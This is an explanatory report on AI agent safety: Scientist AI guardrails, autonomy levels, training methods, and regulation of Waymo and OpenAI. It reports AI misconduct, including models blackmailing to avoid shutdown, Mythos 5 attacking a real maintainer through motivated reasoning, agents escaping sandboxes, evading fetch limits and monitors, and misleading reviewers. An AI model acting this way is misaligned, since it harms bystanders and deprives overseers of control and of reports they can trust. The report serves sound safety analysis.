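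log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If going ahead raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 blocks the action. The same threshold would allow an action that raised the risk from 20% to 50%, because the difference is then only 1.4. An operator would therefore probably want a limit on the absolute risk too.

The safety argument concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far their answers fall short of the training target. They call the largest share of dangerous ones in any group R, and the factor by which training could increase that share C. They then prove, under stated conditions, that

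probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for instance, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a plot had to pass 20 checks, and each check independently failed one time in ten, the plot would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a single flaw made all the checks fail together, it would succeed one time in ten. The argument therefore depends on training not favouring such flaws. They argue that training creates no direct incentive for them, but they support small values of C and R with arguments, not measurements.

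Their result also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of a Predictor. As of 2026, the case for the design is careful but theoretical, and the papers on LawZero's research page include no test of a complete Scientist AI.

Even a perfectly honest Predictor would leave some choices to people. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail, and a forecast that it will survive may also come true. When more than one forecast would prove correct, the surrounding software picks one by explicit rules. Somebody has to write those rules, which in this example could determine whether the bank survives.

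Other researchers have begun to build on the idea. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and other controls, partly independent of the Predictor, back it up. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and prove them safe enough, and ordinary software would check the proofs.

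### Levels of autonomy

A more modest approach is to accept all but the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face (2025), distinguishes five levels of autonomy. The table applies them to a shop that uses AI to handle complaints.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a complaint for a clerk |
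| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a step | Fills in the amount and runs the refund function |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and for how long | Looks up the order, questions the customer, pays the refund and closes the case |
| Fully autonomous agent | The functions themselves, by writing and running new code | Writes a program to pay a refund that the shop's system doesn't allow |

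Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, surveys, news reports and research, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks of agents under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. They found that risks to safety, privacy and security rise with each level. The top level might be different in kind, as security illustrates. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can do things like block it from communicating with outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and may find a way to reach them that the developers never thought of.

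"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit." That is hard to accept, because the paper also finds that agents can become more helpful and efficient as autonomy rises, and it doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Its case is strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic. It gives the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

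Mitchell and colleagues reserve the top level for agents that write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints". By late 2026, coding agents write and run new code all day, but those that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked inside sandboxes, which kept them below that level. An agent's level therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the model, and it can rise if the sandbox fails. In October 2026, Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called for models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default, according to *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026).

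### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2016 Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. (The "want" in the essay's title is a joke about pressure on the people who build and buy AI, and does not mean that tools have desires.)

The economic reason is that people mostly want things done, rather than advice on how to do them. Keeping a person in the loop also limits speed, as in the room-cleaning example, and may eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

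Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to observe and try. Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Finding the limit to within a degree takes on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if each test is at the middle of the remaining range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. More generally, if ε is the acceptable error as a share of the range, the number of tests grows like 1/ε when they are random and like log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them. The Go program AlphaGo likewise reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

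This second argument shows the value of choosing tests, but whoever chooses the tests need not run them. An engineer could ask a predictor which temperature would be most informative, run the test and include the result in the next question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier account of the Scientist AI, makes a similar claim about designing scientific experiments. With ten tests, the engineer loses little except some time. Gwern's argument is much stronger for a robot learning to grip objects, which may need thousands of finely adjusted attempts that no person could approve one by one.

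Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, since it can take no actions. That may be true of the best possible agent, but real agents don't always use their options well. *NewtonBench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents discover scientific laws and found that giving the more capable models a way to run code could make them perform worse. These models stopped exploring too early and settled for poor solutions. Restrictions can also help, as they did with the simulated food orders.

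The spread of agents since 2025 supports the economic argument well. In January 2025, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* noted that companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, and predicted that developers would train the underlying models to act. Agents now finish some week-long software tasks. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that companies make agents because it is good business and their users want them. But buyers have never been offered an equally capable Scientist AI, so the market has not tested that design.

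The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool learns. Developers then improved them with training by trial and error. Engineers turned text predictors into agents by connecting them to a command line, so agents developed from tools more than they outcompeted them in the market.

### What the restrictions cost

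The time human approval takes depends on which steps need it. Suppose an agent's task has 100 steps of one minute each, and a person needs two minutes to check a step. Checking every step triples the total time from 100 minutes to 300. If only five steps are irreversible, checking just those brings the total to 110. Ding and colleagues similarly recommend delegating routine, reversible, low-risk tasks almost completely and involving people more in health and other high-stakes decisions. Someone still has to identify the five steps correctly, and steps that look harmless individually can do damage in combination.

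Bounded services need less supervision but more coordination. Each service has to receive the right information from the others, and a job that fits none of them has to wait until someone builds a new service or does the job by hand.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the Scientist AI has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right about the Predictor, because honesty makes it both more accurate and safer. But a business that used it to check an agent's actions would still have to trade missed harms against false alarms when setting the threshold for blocking. If 100 of a million actions were harmful, a guardrail that blocked 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff who find that only one alarm in a hundred is real will soon want to loosen the threshold. The guardrail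 also adds computing costs, and a small, cheap model may not be able to assess a plan made by a much more capable agent.

### How easily the parts become an agent

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI whom Gwern quotes at length, described a tool as a program that calculates the best action and shows it to the user. An agent carries out the action it calculates, and its code may differ from the tool's by a single line.

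A user could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent by asking which action would best achieve some goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this and says that preventing this will take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails. A company that runs the Predictor on its own servers can check each question and look for such loops, but anyone else who gets a copy of the model can run it without the guardrail.

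The tool's own advice can also lead its owner to give it more agency. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for reaching a goal often uses the AI itself, because the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources. Asked how to reduce prescribing errors, the hospital's planning model might accurately answer that the hospital should let it write the prescriptions, even if it had no desire for power.

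*LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that agents will be more dangerous if excellent planners already exist when they arrive, and considers speeding up research on agents so that agents arrive while planners are still weak. Capable planners and capable agents now both exist, so it is too late to choose which comes first.

### What buyers and rules would have to do

Restricted designs compete best when whoever chooses the AI also pays for its mistakes. Suppose supervising an agent adds £20 to the cost of each job but prevents £10,000 of damage in one job out of 400. The damage prevented averages £25 a job, so a business that would bear all of it will pay for supervision. If customers or strangers would bear half, the business's share is £12.50 and the unsupervised agent is cheaper for it. Liability rules or compulsory insurance could make the business bear the full cost, and a large buyer such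 as a health service could refuse to buy agents that lack approval steps and records.

An approval step works less well when speed decides who wins, as in trading or war, because the first competitor to drop it gains an immediate advantage. A rule would then have to cover all serious competitors, and inspectors would need to verify what an agent can do. A label such as "multi-step agent" is not enough if the operator can add permissions the day after an inspection.

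A guardrail is easier to sell than a replacement for agents, because a company can add it to the agents it already uses. But it might lead companies to give those agents more freedom, so a buyer would need to compare the risk of the guarded agent in its new role with the risk of the more limited agent it replaced.

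## What AI developers can decide

A buyer can turn down an agent that lacks approval steps, but by then a developer has already decided what kinds of agent are on sale. Four decisions belong mainly to developers:

- what material a model learns from
- what conduct they train it toward
- what an agent may reach and do, such as which files it can open and whether it can use the internet
- when to release a model, and to whom

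The first two affect what a model tends to do. Permissions limit the damage if it does the wrong thing, and the release decision determines how many people that damage could reach.

### Leaving things out of the training data

A developer chooses the text that its language model first learns to predict. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

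Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible gain of 57.5, or about a sixth. The filtered model failed twice as much of the test as it otherwise would have (19% instead of 9.5%), which could matter a lot if the hardest problems are also the most dangerous. But the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its last one, probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which a company can't remove from a model it sells for coding.

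Filtering should work better when the dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested it on models that work with proteins and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Durability also matters for Kimi because Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anyone with enough hardware and hacking material can now try to restore what the company removed.

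### How a statement of values enters training

A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage in the voice of a nurse or a swindler, so developers train it further to behave in particular ways. This further training is a large part of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people intend.

Some developers write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-purpose models. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's character and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it, but admits that the models may fall short.

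Writing such a document does not change a model until the developer turns it into training material. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe several ways Anthropic does this:

1. An existing model writes large numbers of documents that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who act in accordance with it. The new model learns from these by predicting them, as it does with any other text.
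2. An existing model drafts answers to hard questions, compares each draft with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it to fit. The new model then trains on the rewritten answers.
3. During training by trial and error, developers reward responses that fit the constitution.

The documents can change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about a value statement after the prediction stage and before any conduct training. Two models given identical conduct training could then end up with different values, depending on which statement they had read about. This makes sense because an example rarely has only one lesson. A model that sees an assistant decline to reveal a patient's records could learn to protect privacy or just to follow hospital policy, and the documents may favour one reading over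 the other.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need its good conduct to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied a failure that the company had reported in 2025. When placed in fictional dilemmas, models from several developers sometimes took drastic steps, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

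They first considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour by accident, but came to think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. As a result, when it faced an unfamiliar situation as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

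The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. They measured how often each copy acted harmfully, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training material are in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads.

| Added training material | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
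| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to very similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The examples in the second row closely resembled the test, yet they helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons helped much more. The advice was the most efficient material, even though it consisted of ordinary conversations in which the dilemma was always the user's. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers didn't rewrite each answer to fit the constitution.

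In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Even adding descriptions of unneeded tools to the training conversations improved conduct somewhat.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn against training directly on cases like the test. They found that this training improved the score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, so the developer loses a warning sign and gains little safety. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

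These results come from small and mid-sized models, and the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its trial-and-error training rewarded cheating. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also found that the effects of training on documents tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning, and that they did not carry over to realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits lasted through later training, but that training was itself aimed at making the model harmless. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's was the harder test of whether the effect lasts.

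Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are partly consistent, because the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* also included training that generalized poorly. Those experiments show that some methods do much better than others on the failures researchers chose to measure, but not that a developer can predict how a larger model will behave in a situation nobody thought to test.

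Once researchers can measure a failure, they may be able to reduce it quite cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks.

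### An attack during a British test

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well several models could hack, using a common exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it.

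A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This was not the only lapse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long jobs, software periodically condenses the record of an agent's work into a summary, which the model then relies on. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person. They then let the model continue, with a simulator responding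 to its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet with only about four additions, when the researchers stopped to ask it, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack to the 16 stopped the attack in most runs, but the model still went ahead in three out of 25.

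Mythos 5 could therefore give the right answer about an attack and carry out the attack anyway. This complicates the finding that training a model to give good advice also improves its actions. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, which suggests that it used them on Mythos 5 too. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

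The researchers also describe "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but did not have the training records to check.

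To find out how common the problem was, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
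| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

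Neither zero in the table is fully reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, and a more capable successor might not hold back. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but if the runs were independent, a model that attempts the attack 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result.

The measured rate of harmful actions can also vary widely between tests. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. Both tests showed an improvement, but Mythos 5.1 did something seriously wrong about a hundred times as often in Anthropic's simulations as in the other test.

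Other developers have had similar trouble. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misconduct by its agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

### Putting human control above the task

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that addresses agents willing to do anything to finish a job. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it wants a revised version to guide development from 2027.

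Under this rule, Mythos 5 should have reported that it could not retrieve the data. But the rule helps only if a model recognises that the task and the rules conflict, and Mythos 5 had reasoned that there was no conflict because the maintainer was part of the exercise. Microsoft would probably need to train its models to be careful about such conclusions as well as to follow the ranking. Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest that the code would work better if the training explained why control comes first.

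The ranking has a drawback, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use. If a coding agent can't connect to a test server, for example, its user would normally want it to try again or look for a permitted alternative. Microsoft has to decide how sure an agent should be that an alternative is permitted before trying it. A stricter standard will leave more harmless jobs unfinished.

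### Permissions

Limiting what an agent can access works whatever its values are. Without an internet connection, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer. AISI used to leave internet access on by default in its hacking tests but no longer does.

Such limits fail when the people in charge are wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and the connection was live. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was among some transcripts with internet access that this search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

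Agents may also find ways around a limit. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes Claude using link-shortening services to get past restrictions in its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it reached data that should have required a fee or an access token. The cases had minimal real-world impact, but they are a good reason to test restrictions against agents that are trying to finish a job, as well as agents that follow their instructions.

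Developers can monitor agents, usually by having another model read their actions and written reasoning. Motivated reasoning weakens this safeguard because it makes the action look acceptable in the written record. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents for this reason. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

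Once a product is on sale, its customers set most of the permissions. The developer can still choose the defaults and require approval for certain actions, at least while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Moonshot, for example, has no such control over copies of its Kimi models that other people run.

### Release

A developer can limit who can use a model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 was available by invitation only, while Anthropic sold a related model, Fable 5, to the public with safety filters. Unless a law requires outside testing, the developer also decides who tests a model before release. eWeek reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing.

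Releasing a model in stages can reveal problems that a short test would miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that tests before deployment are necessary but should not be the main safeguard.

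Monitored use can reveal dangerous behavior that testing misses, partly because it covers more jobs. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 jobs, a test of 1,000 jobs has less than a 10% chance of catching it, while 50,000 monitored jobs would reveal it more than 99% of the time. The people using the model during this monitored stage bear the risk, so it makes sense to start with users who know about the risk and systems they can easily repair.

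### How far competition limits each decision

Competition does little to stop a developer from removing narrow kinds of dangerous training material. A company that buys a model to write billing software will probably never notice that the model is worse at attacking networks. The pressure to keep the material is much greater when it also teaches something customers want. This is one reason Moonshot could not have kept Kimi at its predecessor's 33% without making it worse at ordinary programming.

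Training in good conduct can be cheap too, since three million tokens is a tiny amount of text for a company that trains large models. The greater difficulty is what the rest of the training rewards. Customers can easily see whether an agent reports a job as finished, but not always whether it finished the job or how. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the models had done something they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. A developer that trains its agents to admit failure may therefore lose a side-by-side trial against one that doesn't. Buyers who check the work carefully, or who have already been harmed by a false report, would reverse that incentive.

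The pressure to loosen an agent's permissions comes largely from users who find approvals tiresome. A developer can resist it most easily where a restriction barely hinders the agent's work, such as running a coding agent in a sandbox that already contains everything the job needs. Requiring a person to approve every command is much harder to sustain if a rival's agent can work overnight without approval.

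Competitive pressure is usually strongest when a company decides whether to release a model, because faster progress means that a delay leaves the company further behind. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal estimates, a one-month delay leaves a model about 18% behind that trend. After six months, the model can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest models can. A company with a clear lead can accept a one-month delay and perhaps a six-month one, but a company that is already behind may feel it can accept neither. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shows that a leading company can hold a model back from most customers, and Anthropic could still earn money from the ones it invited.

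Competition does not seem to determine how well agents behave. Anthropic was under commercial pressure throughout 2026, yet its models' misconduct rates in AISI's scenarios ranged from 60% to zero. Even if some models were better at recognizing tests, the range is far too wide to conclude that a developer must accept misconduct at Mythos 5's rate to stay in business.

### One model and the whole industry

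How much one careful developer can reduce the total harm from AI agents depends on the kind of harm. When agents cause harm by accident, the developer's market share matters. Suppose every developer's agents do something harmful in 1% of jobs, and a developer with 30% of the market cuts its own rate to 0.1%. The overall rate falls to 0.73%, so that developer has prevented more than a quarter of the harm on its own.

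Deliberate misuse is different because a criminal needs only one suitable model and can choose the least careful supplier. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of keeping a dangerous ability out of public hands, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would succeed would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one of them raised its own chance to 100%, the combined chance would rise only to about 39%. A developer that is ahead of the others can still delay misuse by withholding the ability, because nobody else can supply it yet.

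A developer can also influence what its competitors build. Anthropic lets anyone use the text of its constitution without asking permission, and Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies will adopt similar training methods. Published accounts of incidents let competitors look for the same faults in their own models. Safety methods can spread this way, particularly when they are inexpensive and make a product more reliable. Persuading competitors to delay a release is much harder, because a company that releases its model while the others wait can take their customers.

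## What governments, institutions and individuals can decide

A public authority can bind every competitor at once, which no single developer can do. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to the public. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

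Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, even though the DMV has no authority outside California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, and so did freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

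This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. After its cars entered construction zones in May, the company paused freeway rides, issued a recall and later resumed service. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the federal road safety regulator that a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and drive in at speed.

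The November incidents showed that the corrections had not been enough. Waymo issued another recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). A separate recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already patched that fault.

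Waymo's overall safety record is good. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was slightly higher.

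Waymo's own figures are similar. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

These averages don't contradict the DMV. Waymo only began offering freeway rides to the public in 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. A car can also be safer than a person on nearly every mile and still handle a closed lane badly. The people at risk in a closed lane are mostly road workers, who did not choose to ride in a driverless car. But if Waymo's freeway driving is safer than people's on the whole, the restriction will lead to some injuries among passengers who now drive themselves. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect.

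### Why the DMV could act within a week

The DMV acted six days after the cars entered the closure on Route 101. It could act that quickly partly because people can see what a car does. A highway patrol officer was present at the second incident, and a video of it spread widely before the public knew about the order.

Waymo also needs permission to operate. The DMV changed the terms of its deployment permit to keep its cars off the freeways until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. Waymo needs a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission, to charge fares. Although a company can lose permission within days, getting it can take months. The commission took from 28 January to 14 August to approve one Waymo filing, according to CPUC (2026).

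The DMV also knew whom to order. Waymo owns every car in its recall and knows which software each one runs, so it could keep the whole fleet off freeways. A ban on freeway driving is also easy to check, because a car on Route 101 is clearly in California and on a freeway, regardless of what its software was designed to do.

Rules that California adopted in 2026 add to these powers. They let emergency officials tell a manufacturer to move its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply. The rules also set standards for the staff who assist cars remotely and require companies to report more data, according to Sierra Daily News.

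The threat of losing a permit is credible because regulators have carried it out. California's DMV suspended Cruise, a rival of Waymo's, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis just over a year after the suspension, citing growing competition and the time and money the robotaxis would need.

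Even here, regulators have incomplete data. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and ten crashes might be a good record over ten million miles but would be a terrible one over 100,000. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage.

### What changes when the agent is software

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's platform for hosting AI models and data sets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer data sets.

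OpenAI did not notice the agents leaving. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping from its test environment, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. Bystanders can see a Waymo in a closed lane, but often only the developer has the records that show what a software agent did.

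OpenAI also had no state permit that California could change, so Attorney General Rob Bonta had to sue under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and the state has to prove its allegations. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. OpenAI can keep testing models in the meantime unless a court orders otherwise.

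The penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading statement to every customer, the total would be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants an order to stop the practices, which would come closest to what the DMV did.

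California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. One category of critical incident is a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and hurts nobody may fit neither category.

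OpenAI was at least identifiable, and because it ran the agents on its own systems, it could shut them down once it knew about them. With a model whose weights are public, such as Moonshot's Kimi, the operator could be anyone with enough hardware, in any country. A regulator could still control such an agent's access to the banks, cloud companies and websites it needs by overseeing those businesses. They would have to be able to tell an agent from a person, and one person's agent from another's.

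Governments could give software agents some of the features that made Waymo easy to regulate. They could license tests of models skilled at hacking, require developers to keep records that inspectors can read, and make each agent carry an identifier traceable to a responsible company. These measures would probably work best for agents running in large data centres. California licenses a few dozen driverless car companies, but licensing every small firm that sets up an agent would be expensive to enforce.

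### Powers held, powers used and effects shown

People can easily confuse having a power with using it, and using it with changing an outcome, especially in announcements. The table shows the situation as of early December 2026.

| Public body | What it can do | What it has done | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | Barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways | Those cars have left the freeways, but their ability to handle closures is still unproven |
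| California attorney general | Sue under general law | Sued OpenAI | No court order yet |
| European Commission | Evaluate models, restrict sales, impose fines | Questioned Anthropic and OpenAI | No known restriction or fine |
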